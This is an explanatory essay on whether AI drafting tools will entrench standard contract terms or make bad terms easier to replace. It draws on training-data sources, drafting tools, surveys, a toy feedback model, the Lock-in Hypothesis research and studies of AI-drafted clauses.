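# Will AI drafting freeze contract terms and institutional rules?

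## Standard contract terms and how AI now drafts them

Most contracts contain a great deal of boilerplate, the standard wording that lawyers and businesses copy from one deal to the next with little or no negotiation. Because people copy the wording, a clause can remain in use after the reason for it is gone, and a known mistake can turn up in new contracts for years. AI systems now draft and review a growing share of contracts. Because they learned from existing contracts, they may entrench today's wording, but they may instead make it easier to replace. The same question arises for other rules that people write by adapting older text, such as statutes and treaties.

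Copying an old contract can carry over terms that nobody chose for the new deal. Suppose a small manufacturer wants to show a new design to a possible supplier. The manager opens the confidentiality agreement from last year's talks with a different supplier and changes the names and the date. The old agreement protected only papers stamped "confidential", so the new one does too, although most of this year's drawings carry no stamp. If the manager had no old agreement to copy, he or she could have found one online. *ContractNLI* (2021), a dataset for teaching software to read contracts, consists of confidentiality agreements found through search engines and in EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s public database of company filings.

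In this example, last year's agreement is the precedent document, the earlier contract that serves as the starting draft for a new one. The stamped-papers rule is a default term, the wording that ends up in a document unless someone changes it. If most recent confidentiality agreements also protected unstamped papers, that broader clause would be the market term, the version used in most recent deals of the same kind. If the manufacturer kept sending out the narrow clause even though the broader one was freely available, lawyers would call the narrow clause sticky, meaning that it persists after a better term is available to the parties. A market term can also be sticky, because a very common clause can still be worse than an available alternative.

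A legal default rule, by contrast, is the rule a court applies when the contract has no term on the point. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites the English case of Taylor v. Caldwell (1863), in which a music hall burned down and the contract had no term covering fire. The court treated the hall's continued existence as an implied condition of both sides' duties.

Default terms can be used very widely without AI. Apple supplies a licence that applies to every app in its App Store unless the developer opts out. *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting* (Nenadic, 2026) reports that nearly a million apps use it. Online generators, which assemble a document from ready-made clauses, produced 18% of the privacy policies on the Swiss websites that Nenadic's group studied.

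### How an AI tool produces a clause

A fully equipped drafting tool combines a language model, a search through the organisation's own documents, a playbook of preferred positions, a comparison with market terms and a human reviewer. Many tools have only some of these.

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text from a vast body of examples, including contracts, and can then draft, compare and revise documents. Many contracts are publicly available because SEC rules require public companies to file their "material contracts", roughly those that matter to the company and fall outside its ordinary business. In *The Material Contracts Corpus*, Adelson and Nyarko (2025) collected 1,038,766 of these contracts, dating from 2000 to 2023, partly to help people build AI tools for contracting. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), a training collection for language models, includes tens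 of millions of documents from EDGAR, the SEC's filing database. The companies behind the best-known chatbots disclose little about their training data, but they probably used these filings too, since the collection is large and free.

The prevailing term therefore enters a model during training, but which term prevails depends on the contracts in the training data. Filed contracts are not a representative sample of all contracts. *CUAD* (2021), an earlier dataset from the same filings, comes with a warning that they are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general. In Adelson and Nyarko's collection, employment and pension agreements make up 39% of the filings, and supply and service contracts only 7%. Half the filings date from 2010 or earlier, and the yearly number has fallen since a peak in 2005. The most common wording in such a collection may be the market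 term of fifteen years ago rather than today's.

Users cannot change a model's training, but they can override its default terms by asking for specific ones. Someone who asks a chatbot for "a confidentiality agreement" leaves the terms to the model unless they specify some, such as coverage of unstamped drawings. Experiments are needed to show how reliably models follow such requests when they go against common practice. Arbel and Hoffman tested a related task, in which models had to restore a hidden clause. The models were nearly perfect on commercially normal terms and right about 60% of the time on idiosyncratic ones.

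Some tools then use retrieval, which means they search the organisation's own contracts for similar clauses and add them to the model's input. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that finds comparable clauses in a company's legacy contracts, checks whether the clause under review is acceptable, and proposes a revision if it isn't. Experts decide the edge cases and the high-stakes clauses. Law firms are building their own versions. According to LawFuel's *Shoosmiths Launches Microsoft-linked AI Contract Review Platform* (2026), the British firm Shoosmiths unveiled a tool in June 2026 that compares drafts with the firm's precedents and playbooks and flags deviations. Senior lawyers sign off the result.

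Retrieval draws on the organization's past contracts, much as the manager did by opening last year's file. To replace an old term in future drafts, someone has to remove the old contracts from the store or mark a new one as preferred. Requesting a different term in the chat window changes only that draft.

The next document is the playbook, which sets out the positions an organisation prefers on each point. Microsoft's Legal Agent, which reached early-access customers in the United States in spring 2026, reviews contracts clause by clause inside Word, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft puts an AI legal agent inside Word for contract review*. According to Microsoft's guide, *Get started with the Legal Agent (Frontier)*, the agent breaks the playbook into topics, lists the rules and example clauses under each, and saves the result as a reusable set of instructions, which the user can correct.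 It then goes through a contract topic by topic, using green for topics that comply with the rules, light red for those that need a change, and dark red for those where whole clauses must be added or removed. For the red topics, it proposes edits as tracked changes.

An instruction has more reach in the playbook than at any other step, because one edited rule governs every later review. A mistake in the playbook is repeated just as reliably. If the manufacturer's playbook contains the stamped-papers rule, the agent will mark the narrow clause green and propose changes to a supplier's better clause.

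Some tools also compare the draft with market terms. Such tools predate generative AI. Bloomberg Law launched its Draft Analyzer in 2015 as a "what's market" tool (Dewey B Strategic, *Bloomberg Law adds drop and drag M&A Draft Analyzer for transactional lawyers*, 2021), and the current version checks a draft against more than 2.3 million EDGAR documents (Bloomberg Law, *Draft Analyzer*). Spellbook, which sells AI drafting software, released a tool for spotting off-market terms in July 2024 (Artificial Lawyer, *Spellbook Launches Contract 'Benchmarks' to Show What's Market*, 2024) and its successor, Compare to Market, on 13 January 2026. The user names the type of agreement, the jurisdiction and the deal context, and the software shows where each key term falls within the spread of terms in thousands of similar agreements (Stevenson, *Introducing Compare to Market*, 2026). At launch it covered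 14 contract types and 15 to 20 points in each (Artificial Lawyer, *Spellbook Rolls Out Compare to Market*, 2026). A month later, Spellbook's marketing cited more than 2,300 contract types, a figure almost certainly counted differently.

A one-click fix brings in the market term most directly. Pajkovic describes one in that Spellbook marketing page, which swaps a weak term for a "market-standard alternative". A user can still instruct the tool to favour one side. Draft Analyzer has a slider for this, though Bloomberg Law promotes the underlying feature as helping the client while keeping the language in line with "market norms". Seeing the full range of terms also helps, because a lawyer who knows that a fifth of recent deals contain a different clause can use that figure to argue for it.

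Spellbook gets some of its figures from customers, who can share anonymised statistics in return for free access, and the pool updates continuously. A term that the software recommends this year may therefore count as evidence of market practice next year, creating a feedback loop in which AI-drafted text becomes evidence for later drafts. Because the pool holds facts such as the average interest rate on late payments, the loop would affect the numbers in contracts rather than their wording.

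Last, a person reviews the draft. In Microsoft's tool, the user accepts or dismisses each proposed edit, or clicks "Accept All". Reviewers were comparing contracts with market terms well before AI. The law student who wrote *Artificial Incompetence?* spent a summer checking suppliers' mark-ups of data-centre contracts for "non-market or disadvantageous terms". A reviewer can overrule any earlier step, but the colours and flags direct attention to clauses that deviate from the usual terms, so they don't draw attention to a bad clause that everyone uses.

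### How widely lawyers and businesses use these tools

Professional bodies report that lawyers' use of AI is growing fast. The State Bar of Texas reported in *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) that 62% of the state's attorneys used AI, up from 30% two years earlier. The Association of Corporate Counsel (2025), a body for companies' in-house lawyers, and the software vendor Everlaw surveyed 657 people in 30 countries and found that 52% were actively using generative AI, up from 23% the year before. Law360, a legal news service, found in *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) that 70% of the 395 law-firm attorneys who answered its survey used AI at least once a week.

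Vendors report higher figures. Ironclad, which sells contract software, puts AI use among legal professionals at 92% in its *2026 State of AI Report* (2026). Bloomberg Law, which also sells tools, bases *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) on more than 700 responses. Such figures deserve some caution. A claim that 97% of lawyers use generative AI circulated in the profession in 2025 until National Law Review's *Behind the 97%* (2025) questioned the method behind it.

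These figures count lawyers who use AI for any task, often one that doesn't involve contracts. In Texas the most common use was legal research. The Daily Record (2026), summarising an industry report on law firms, gives 49% for drafting contracts and 74% for document review. On the business side, the vendor Icertis reports that 44% of companies use AI for contract review and another 20% use it to mark up changes. But in a survey by the vendor Sirion and World Commerce & Contracting (WorldCC), an association for contract managers, only 16% said they were using AI or machine learning, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse AI?* (2026). The gap is probably due to the wording of the questions. That survey asked which software tools organisations had deployed, while others asked individuals whether they used AI at all, so a lawyer using a chatbot in a browser would be counted only in the others.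 Nenadic describes the evidence on small firms and laypeople who draft without a lawyer as scarce.

Whether AI freezes contract terms depends more on how people set the tools up than on how many people have them, and the surveys agree fairly well that few teams have adapted the tools to their own playbooks. In the WorldCC and Sirion survey, 13% had digitised playbooks. Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse Embraces AI…And Does Little With It* (2026) reports a survey by LegalOn, another vendor, in which 92% of in-house teams used AI but only 8.8% were at the stage where it draws on their own playbooks and policies, with a further 2% beyond that. The 2% was two respondents, so only about a hundred people answered. Still, Lawyers Weekly's *Australian legal teams lead the world on AI use* reports a similar pattern, with 67% of legal teams using general-purpose chatbots and most specialist legal AI running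 in its default settings. Among Texas attorneys who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT.

For most users, then, the retrieval and playbook steps are missing or barely set up. Their drafts depend on the model's training, what they type, and their own review of the result. If AI drafting does favour prevailing terms, few organisations have yet done much to prevent it.

### Three views of the effect

One view is that AI drafting will freeze existing terms, because the tools reproduce common terms and so make them more common. The opposite view is that AI will make bad terms easier to change, since software can find a faulty clause in thousands of contracts and draft a replacement for each at little cost. A third view is that shared standards are worth keeping, because people know what familiar wording means, and the bodies that publish standard forms can correct them centrally.

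Practitioners differ on whether AI makes contracting more flexible. WorldCC's *AI in contracting 2026* (2026) contains a warning that simply moving today's contract tasks into AI systems "will add to inflexibility". Joe Green, chief innovation officer at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, told Law360 that language models let lawyers tailor points in agreements with a precision that used to be too expensive.

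Much of the disagreement depends on why bad terms persist. Quick AI review should help a great deal if lawyers keep these terms because nobody has time to check them, but it may help very little if they keep them because a lone departure from the standard is risky. People also interpret the profession's past corrections differently, especially in government bonds, where two faulty clauses took years to fix. They make different assumptions about what models do when an instruction conflicts with common practice. They also disagree about how long any freeze would last. It could last a few years, until the next lawsuit exposes the clause, or far longer if the people and institutions that might revise the rules come to depend on the same systems.

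## The view that AI drafting will freeze existing terms

The argument that AI will freeze contract terms starts with the quality of the contracts that models learn from. Ken Adams, who wrote *A Manual of Style for Contract Drafting*, has spent his career cataloguing defects in ordinary contract language, such as "represents and warrants", a phrase he considers pointless and confusing. He blames generations of copying and expects AI to continue it. He wrote in Adams Contracts' *AI and Contracts* that AI trained on defective drafting "will serve up that dysfunction", and in *Being an Informed Consumer of Contract Language Will Always Matter* that "AI can't fix incoherence, only replicate it". When the law firm Allen & Overy offered the reassurance that its drafting tool would do well with "gold-standard precedents", Adams answered that such precedents are very rare.

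Adams has a commercial interest because he heads Adams Contracts, a division of the software company LegalSifter that offers customisable templates. The division's *What to Use for Drafting Contracts* (2025) ends by presenting those templates as the only option for people who want good contracts quickly and cheaply.

His evidence is also mostly anecdotal. In Adams Contracts' *AI Contract Drafting* (2025), he examined a confidentiality agreement that a LinkedIn user had posted to show off ChatGPT's drafting. It opened with "WHEREAS", followed by "NOW, THEREFORE", and included a traditional recital of consideration, a statement that each side is giving something of value. Adams had criticised the same features in a template from Practical Law, a legal reference service. These features do little harm, and a single document is weak evidence of a general pattern.

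One of Adams's contacts asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to assess a draft article by Adams. Claude's reply defended the established wording on the ground that "litigated language has known meaning". In *Claude Invokes the Fallacy of “Tested” Contract Language!*, Adams objected that a clause usually reaches court because it was unclear. Many lawyers would agree with Claude. Still, a model may supply a drafter with an old clause and then, if asked whether to replace it, give the standard argument for keeping it.

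Eliza Mik, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, gives a technical reason to expect AI drafting to freeze existing terms. In *Contractual Deepfakes*, Mik (2026) argues that language models reproduce "statistically dominant word patterns", so they favour what is frequent over what is recent. Her example is the English law on liquidated damages, the sums that a contract fixes in advance as payable on breach. For a century the leading case was Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre, under which courts asked whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss. In Cavendish v. Makdessi in 2015, the UK Supreme Court adopted the more permissive test of whether the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interests. Models have over 110 years of clauses written with Dunlop in mind to draw on. Mik counts 13 years of clauses written for the newer case, though 11 is closer, because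 she starts from a 2013 appeal ruling that the Supreme Court reversed.

Mik doubts that detailed instructions solve the problem, because a model may ignore them and fall back on common wording. She also maintains that language models cannot reason at all. That claim is out of date, but the freezing argument requires only that models favour common wording. This tendency is evidently partial, since the models Arbel and Hoffman tested restored most of the unusual clauses, and pure recitation would have restored almost none.

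### From one draft to the next

A tilt in a single draft would matter little if nothing carried it forward. The freezing argument therefore depends on a feedback loop.

In the example of the manufacturer with the unstamped drawings, suppose now that most confidentiality agreements protect only stamped papers. If the manager asks a chatbot for an agreement without naming any terms, it will probably produce the narrow clause. If the manager asks for the broader clause, the supplier's review software may flag it as off-market. The supplier's lawyer asks for the usual wording, and the manager, who wants the parts, agrees. The signed agreement goes into both companies' files, where their retrieval tools will find it, and perhaps into a vendor's statistics. If it is important enough, a public company files it with the SEC, and it can end up in a collection like Adelson and Nyarko's. It then becomes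 one more example of the narrow clause for later models and lawyers to draw on.

Conrad Everhard and Leonard Nuara, founding partners of Flatiron Law Group, make this argument about large deals. In *The legal profession's monoculture trap in the AI age* (2026), they warn that a lawyer with a better but less common argument may drop it because it sounds "non-market" beside the model's answer. They expect the range of terms to keep narrowing as AI-drafted contracts become training data, since "there is no equilibrium other than convergence". Their firm sells the judgment of senior lawyers in competition with rivals that put AI first, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They think convergence may be just fine for routine confidentiality agreements, but they worry about the unusual indemnity or price formula that a merger needs.

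A clause that software flags as unusual can stay in the contract if there is a good reason for it. Bloomberg Government's *Generative AI Changes the Contract Game. Not Using It Is Risky* describes contract software that finds 20 standard liability clauses and three off-market ones, after which an AI layer helps the user check whether the three had a commercial reason or were included by oversight. Nobody checks whether the 20 standard clauses had a commercial reason, though.

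The filings are also slow to reflect new risks. Bloomberg analysts searched more than 670 technology service and development agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that they rarely addressed risks specific to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026). A model trained on those agreements would learn to omit those risks.

Public filings are probably the weakest part of the feedback loop, because most contracts never become public. The loop is more direct inside a company whose drafting tool searches its own past contracts. No published study appears to have traced a single clause through the whole loop. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has raised a similar concern about AI in the courts.

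### A toy model of the loop

A small calculation shows what the loop could do and what would stop it. The numbers are invented. Suppose every contract of some type contains either an old term or a better one, and the better term has share p. In each round, drafters produce a new set of contracts with AI, and the next model learns from that set. The better term's next share is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

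The exponent a measures sharpening, the tendency to produce the most common option more often than it occurs in the training data. When a = 1, the new contracts match the old ones and each term's share stays the same, but when a is above 1, the more common term gains share. In the table, a better term that starts at 30% falls to 5% in three rounds when a = 1.5.

| Round | a = 1, start at 30% | a = 1.5, start at 30% | a = 1.5, start at 60% | a = 1.5, start at 30%, 12% deliberate revisions |
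|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 22% | 65% | 31% |
| 2 | 30% | 13% | 71% | 33% |
| 3 | 30% | 5% | 80% | 34% |

The decline speeds up at first because each round raises the odds, which are 3 to 7 at 30%, to the power a. A minority term therefore falls further behind every time.

One source of sharpening is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so for a single choice between two options, a = 1/T. A temperature of 1 leaves a 30% option at 30%, a temperature of about 0.67 gives a = 1.5, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the likelier option. This match is exact only if the model's starting probabilities equal the real shares and the choice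 between the two terms depends on a single word. A real clause involves many word choices. Later stages of training can also sharpen output, as can a reviewer who changes every off-market term back. So a is best read as a property of the whole loop, which no single setting controls.

Sharpening spreads whichever term holds the majority, whether old or new. In the column that starts at 60%, the better term already holds the majority, and sharpening speeds its spread. If a campaign carried a new clause past the halfway mark, AI drafting would complete its spread.

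But a model chooses among wordings, and a term can have several, so a term that most contracts contain can still become less common. Suppose 60% of contracts contain the better term in three equally common wordings, 20% each, and the other 40% contain the old term in one wording. If a model chooses among the four wordings with a = 1.5, the better term drops to 51% after one round and, if its wordings stay equally common, to 39% after two. Old boilerplate copied word for word therefore has an advantage over a reform that each firm drafts in its own way.

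Deliberate revision can offset sharpening. If a fraction m of each round's contracts comes from drafters who always insist on the better term, and the rest follow the formula, then with a = 1.5 and a 30% start, m must be slightly over 10% to hold the better term's share steady. At 5%, the share falls and settles near 7% of contracts. At 12%, it grows slowly and passes half in the ninth round. Everhard and Nuara's claim that convergence is the only equilibrium is therefore too strong, since a modest but steady minority of such drafters can prevent it.

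It is unclear whether such a minority exists. Adams concedes that AI could in theory give users back some control over drafting, because they have to state what they want instead of accepting whatever an old contract contains. He doubts that many will do this, since even a fairly short contract takes dozens of decisions. One user he quotes in *Hey Big AI, I'm Open to Doing the Ken-Bot Thing* always tells AI to follow Adams's style manual, and finds it decent at removing archaic words but far from excellent. Adams also points out in *You Can't Count on Prompting Your Way Out of AI Dysfunction* (Adams on Contract Drafting, 2025) that users can correct only the defects they can spot.

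The toy model also exaggerates how fast the better term declines, because each round's contracts replace all the earlier ones, whereas real training data accumulates. If new contracts made up a tenth of the pool in each round, the better term's share would fall only from 30% to about 29% in the first round. Accumulation would also slow the spread of any new term that lawyers wanted to introduce.

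### Evidence from chatbot users

The most developed research on this kind of loop concerns beliefs. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced. The researchers define lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while alternatives fade. They tested this hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

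In the mathematical model, people estimate an unknown number. At each step, each person takes a new, noisy measurement. An AI combines everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each person blends with their own measurements. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence even though it already includes their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

Whether this does lasting damage depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. There are N agents, one AI and N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ2, where a weight of 1 means treating it as just as reliable as one's own. Suppose one person becomes more confident by one unit. The AI's confidence rises by λ1, and after the AI broadcasts its belief, each person's confidence rises by λ1 × λ2. The total increase across all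 the people is (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 units. If that product is above 1, the feedback grows with every cycle while fresh measurements keep adding only a fixed amount of information, so early errors overwhelm later evidence.

Qiu and colleagues proved that the group is certain to converge on the true value when the product is 1 or less, and has no chance of doing so when it is higher. They also ran 15 numerical checks at each setting. The runs moved toward the true value when the product was 0.9, but every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

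The threshold looks easy to cross if the AI adds up everyone's confidence in full. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 on each side are then enough. If the AI instead gave each person a weight of one hundredth, the product would equal λ2, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to scale down their trust as a group grows, so a large N does not guarantee lock-in. The theorem also does not establish how far from the truth the group ends up.

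Qiu and colleagues' simulation had 100 agents, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including population decline and the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model. They treated it as an expert, but it only summarised their own views. On a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end, opinions on every topic ended up bunched near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the agents began divided, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds most were close to 0.9.

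This shows that the loop can produce agreement without new information, but it is weak evidence about people. All 100 agents and the authority were copies of one model, so they may have shared a bias towards the same answer, and the agents were instructed to consult the authority every time. No new evidence arrived during the runs, and Qiu and colleagues list this as something better simulations should add.

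The real-world data came from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in the users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

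Qiu and colleagues first tested whether diversity fell over time. On these value-laden concepts, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. Across all concepts, it fell for both groups. The rise did not depend on one measure, since GPT-3.5-turbo conversations became significantly more diverse on three of the six. They suggest that people may have been making better use of the models' versatility.

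They then looked at the dates when the site switched to a newer model version. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on a switching date would point to the new version as the cause. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches for which they had data. Other measures gave mixed results for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, and one pointed upwards. Among the heaviest 1% of users, with controls for language, time and other factors, version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the effect was significant on only two.

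Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. What people type into a chatbot only roughly indicates what they believe, and a new version may attract different uses as soon as it is released. They couldn't establish why the drops occurred. Their mathematical model also leaves out factors that work in the opposite direction, including fact-checking by users and abilities that models acquire without learning from people.

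### From beliefs to contract terms

In the mathematical model, everyone gets a new measurement at every step. Few contract clauses are tested so regularly, because most contracts end without a dispute and nobody learns whether the wording would have held. This should make a bad term harder to dislodge than a false belief. But when evidence does come, it can reach everyone at once, in a court ruling or a new statute that lawyers must follow, and that could make a bad term easier to dislodge.

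Converging on a contract term also differs from converging on a false number, because it isn't necessarily a mistake. A hundred companies that adopt the same notice clause may simply have saved time, and a clause can be worth more because others use it. There may be no single right answer either, since a liability cap that suits the supplier can hurt the customer. And lawyers can keep using a term they know is defective, so changing their beliefs may not change their contracts. The research by Qiu and colleagues supports the claim that a loop can narrow what people express, but it provides little evidence of how strong the loop is for contracts.

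### Lawyers already copy

One objection is that this is already ordinary practice, and Adams agrees. In *If “Thinking Is Not Popular These Days,” What Does That Mean*, published in Adams on Contract Drafting, he writes that drafters have been copying and pasting "since forever" because working out every provision afresh takes an unrealistic amount of thought. If AI only speeds up this copying, terms that were already stuck will stay stuck, but AI will not have caused the freeze.

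AI seems to bring copied terms into contracts that used to go without them. The law firm Harris Sliwoski observes that before generative AI, most non-lawyers couldn't produce a 25-page commercial contract. They adapted an old agreement, downloaded a form or wrote something short, and the result had serious, obvious gaps. Now a five-page deal can become a 35-page contract. Some of those gaps were useful because the law's default rules filled them, and judges and legislators can update those rules for everyone. A long generated contract fills the gaps with boilerplate, which doesn't change when the default rules do. Nenadic expects wealthy clients to keep hiring lawyers for high-stakes deals, so this effect should be strongest in small and routine contracts.

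AI drafting's effect on uniformity is harder to judge. Copying by hand preserves much variety because each firm copies from its own files. If thousands of firms draft with a few models, those differences could shrink, and the same defect could appear in all their contracts at once. Everhard and Nuara add that when both sides use one model, neither is well placed to catch the other's mistakes. Benchmarking also encourages uniformity. Law Insider's *How AI + Standardization Will Change Contract Review Forever* describes future software that judges a clause against "a broader market consensus" as well as one organisation's preferences.

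However, Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that models differ so much in how they treat breach of contract that choosing one is itself a legal judgment. Firms that connect a model to their own precedents also keep some of their variety, though few have done so yet. How much uniformity AI adds will depend on how many models lawyers use and how much they adapt them.

The strongest reply to the objection is that people may trust generated contracts too readily. A lawyer who adapts a familiar template usually knows where it came from, and Mik notes that any change to it is easy to see. Nobody can trace a generated clause to a source or say for certain why it is there, but Mik expects its polish to discourage careful review. Lawyers trusted old precedents too, sometimes only because the wording was familiar. But a manager who downloaded a form had some reason to suspect that it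 was written for a different deal. The same manager is likely to be less suspicious of a generated contract that has the right names and appears to have been written for this deal.

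## The view that AI will make bad terms easier to change

The opposite view is that bad terms survive because changing them takes time and legal knowledge, so a tool that reduces the need for both should make them easier to replace. The manager in the earlier example would have needed time to read last year's confidentiality agreement closely, legal knowledge to work out a better clause, and some of both to explain the change to the supplier, so the manager copied the agreement instead.

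AI could make it worthwhile to fix clauses that cost too much to fix with a lawyer. Williams (2025), in *Generative Contracts*, cites an average of $345 an hour for consumer lawyers in the United States. Suppose a better clause is worth $800 to a small business, and a lawyer needs three hours to find the fault, write a replacement and explain it. The lawyer would charge $1,035, so a sensible owner would keep the bad clause. With a chatbot subscription at $20 a month, the change would be worth making, provided the other side agreed to it.

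Drafting has become much faster. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a trial in which the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the tools took seconds. The lawyers' drafts were reliable, meaning accurate and legally adequate, 56.7% of the time. The average tool scored 57%, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3%. The best lawyer scored 70%, which is one fewer reliable draft than Gemini out of 30.

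The tools also flagged more faults. In high-risk scenarios, tools built for lawyers gave explicit warnings in 83% of outputs and general chatbots in 55%, while the lawyers gave none, even about a penalty clause that New York courts might refuse to enforce. The lawyers were better at working out what the client wanted and at avoiding needless concessions. The models in this trial are more than a year old, so current ones should do better.

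The cost argument is strongest if bad terms are accidents, because then nobody is defending them. Hoffman, in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*, suggests that much of the mess in consumer contracts may come from mindless copying rather than a scheme against customers. The vendor Spellbook looked for such accidents in more than 3,000 contracts between companies, filed with the SEC over two decades, and reported drafting issues in 60% of them (Carolino 2026, *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*). It rated 2.5% as high-risk, meaning that the error changed the agreement's meaning to one party's serious disadvantage. Spellbook has an obvious interest in a high count, and its figures cover only mistakes within a document. A clause can be free of such mistakes and still be a bad market term.

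### Contracts for people without a lawyer

People who could never afford a lawyer have the most to gain from cheap drafting. Williams, a law professor in California, used plain-language prompts to ask GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, for 13 types of contract. One prompt was "Write an employment contract for Small Corp." followed by a name, a salary and a job title. Most of the contracts were a page or two long. Williams judged them usable and almost certainly enforceable, but worse than a lawyer's work. The commercial lease didn't mention subletting, and the confidentiality agreement capitalised its main defined term inconsistently. Williams argues that the right comparison for many users is a handshake deal, and that the generated contracts are probably at least as good.

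He also worked through an invented example in which Alice sells her friend Bob a used car for $5,000. Under GPT-4's first draft, Bob would buy the car "as is" and pay for any later repairs. When Bob asked what the clause meant, the model explained it and described it as standard in used-car sales. The friends then asked for more protection for Bob, and the model drafted a 30-day warranty with repairs capped at $1,000. Alice accepted the change after the model noted that both of them would have to agree to it.

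Here the model did all the expensive work in a few seconds. But it started with the market term, which changed only because Bob questioned it and Alice was willing to give it up.

Online contract generators offer only a ready-made set of clauses, so users who want a different clause can't get it from them. Nenadic expects AI to combine the generators' low cost with individual drafting, and calls the trend "mass personalization". He also mentions two people who made the news for using ChatGPT to sell, or try to sell, a home. Both still hired a lawyer to review the contract.

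People who don't hire a lawyer may also be using a cheap model. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small models write nearly 9,000 clauses of 22 kinds. They graded each clause by its worst score on any of nine measures, so a well-written clause with one unlawful provision still got a low grade. About 24% were ready to use and 23% were problematic or potentially unenforceable. The problematic share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

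These rates are probably worse than in everyday drafting, because Narayanan and Singh aimed each prompt at a particular kind of failure. AI models did most of the grading, and one of them was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite itself. Still, a layperson would have trouble telling the good clauses from the bad, since most looked professional.

### Choosing terms by their results

AI could also help people decide which clause to use. *Predictive Contracting* (Williams 2019) proposes that a company record how its past contracts turned out and use a model to find links between wording and results. A buyer might learn, for example, that version A of a delivery clause is 10% more likely than version B to end in late delivery by a certain type of supplier. Drafters, most of whom now have only a hunch, would then have evidence against a market term.

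Williams named two obstacles: companies kept little data on their contracts' terms and results, and they lacked the tools to analyse it. Language models have largely solved the problem for terms. In 2019 some large law firms still had junior lawyers type terms into a database, and one product needed at least 50 labelled contracts before it could recognise a new kind of clause.

Results are harder to collect, and a company needs many of them. Suppose 20% of deliveries are late under version B and 22% under version A. A company would need about 6,500 contracts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Lawsuits are much rarer, so if 1% of contracts with one clause end in court and 1.1% with the other, the company would need about 163,000 of each. Even then, the companies that chose version A may differ from those that chose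 version B in other ways that cause delays.

Predictive contracting can help a drafter choose between versions of a clause already in circulation, but a new clause has no results yet, so somebody else has to try it first. If AI drafting makes contracts more uniform, there will also be fewer differences to learn from. A company with thousands of contracts will know far more than a small supplier negotiating with it, and Williams lists this inequality of information among the risks.

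### Reading the terms that nobody reads

Consumers rarely negotiate contracts and hardly ever read them. Williams cites research in which only one or two in every thousand online shoppers read the licence agreement. Companies that know this have little reason to offer balanced terms, according to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship.

Arbel and Becher (2022), in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, proposed that language models could read contracts for consumers. A "smart reader" would put a contract into simple language, explain what its terms mean for a particular customer, and rank it against competitors' contracts. Their later study, *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, reported that models shortened contracts by 66.9% and saved nearly 15 minutes of reading, without losing much essential information. The version of the abstract that Public Citizen posted gives 49% for the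 reduction in length, but both versions report that the text became much easier to read.

Understanding a bad term doesn't let a customer change it, though. Someone who learns that a streaming service can raise its price without notice can only accept the term or go elsewhere. Smart readers would put pressure on the service only if a rival offered something better and enough customers cared to switch. When every company in a market uses the same clause, ranking their contracts won't help customers find a better one. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* argues that AI agents making such decisions on people's behalf need not recreate today's anti-consumer arrangements. An agent that could walk away from a bad contract without wasting its owner's time would put more pressure on companies than a summary does.

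Regulators may benefit more from automated contract reading than customers do, because they can order a company to change its terms. *Text to Trust* (2025) trained models to sort clauses into fair and unfair, then ran the best of them on terms of service from thousands of websites. A consumer agency could use such a tool to look for one unfair clause across a whole industry, which would be impossible by hand. Arbel and Becher also warn that judges and policymakers might assume that consumers with smart readers can look after themselves, and become less vigilant too early.

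### Repairing one clause in 5,000 contracts

AI seems most likely to make change easier when the same fault appears in many of a company's contracts. Reviewing many signed agreements for unusual clauses is already routine in due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before a deal (*RagHarnessDebugger*, 2026). Williams found that AI vendors had focused more on reviewing and managing signed contracts than on any other stage of contracting.

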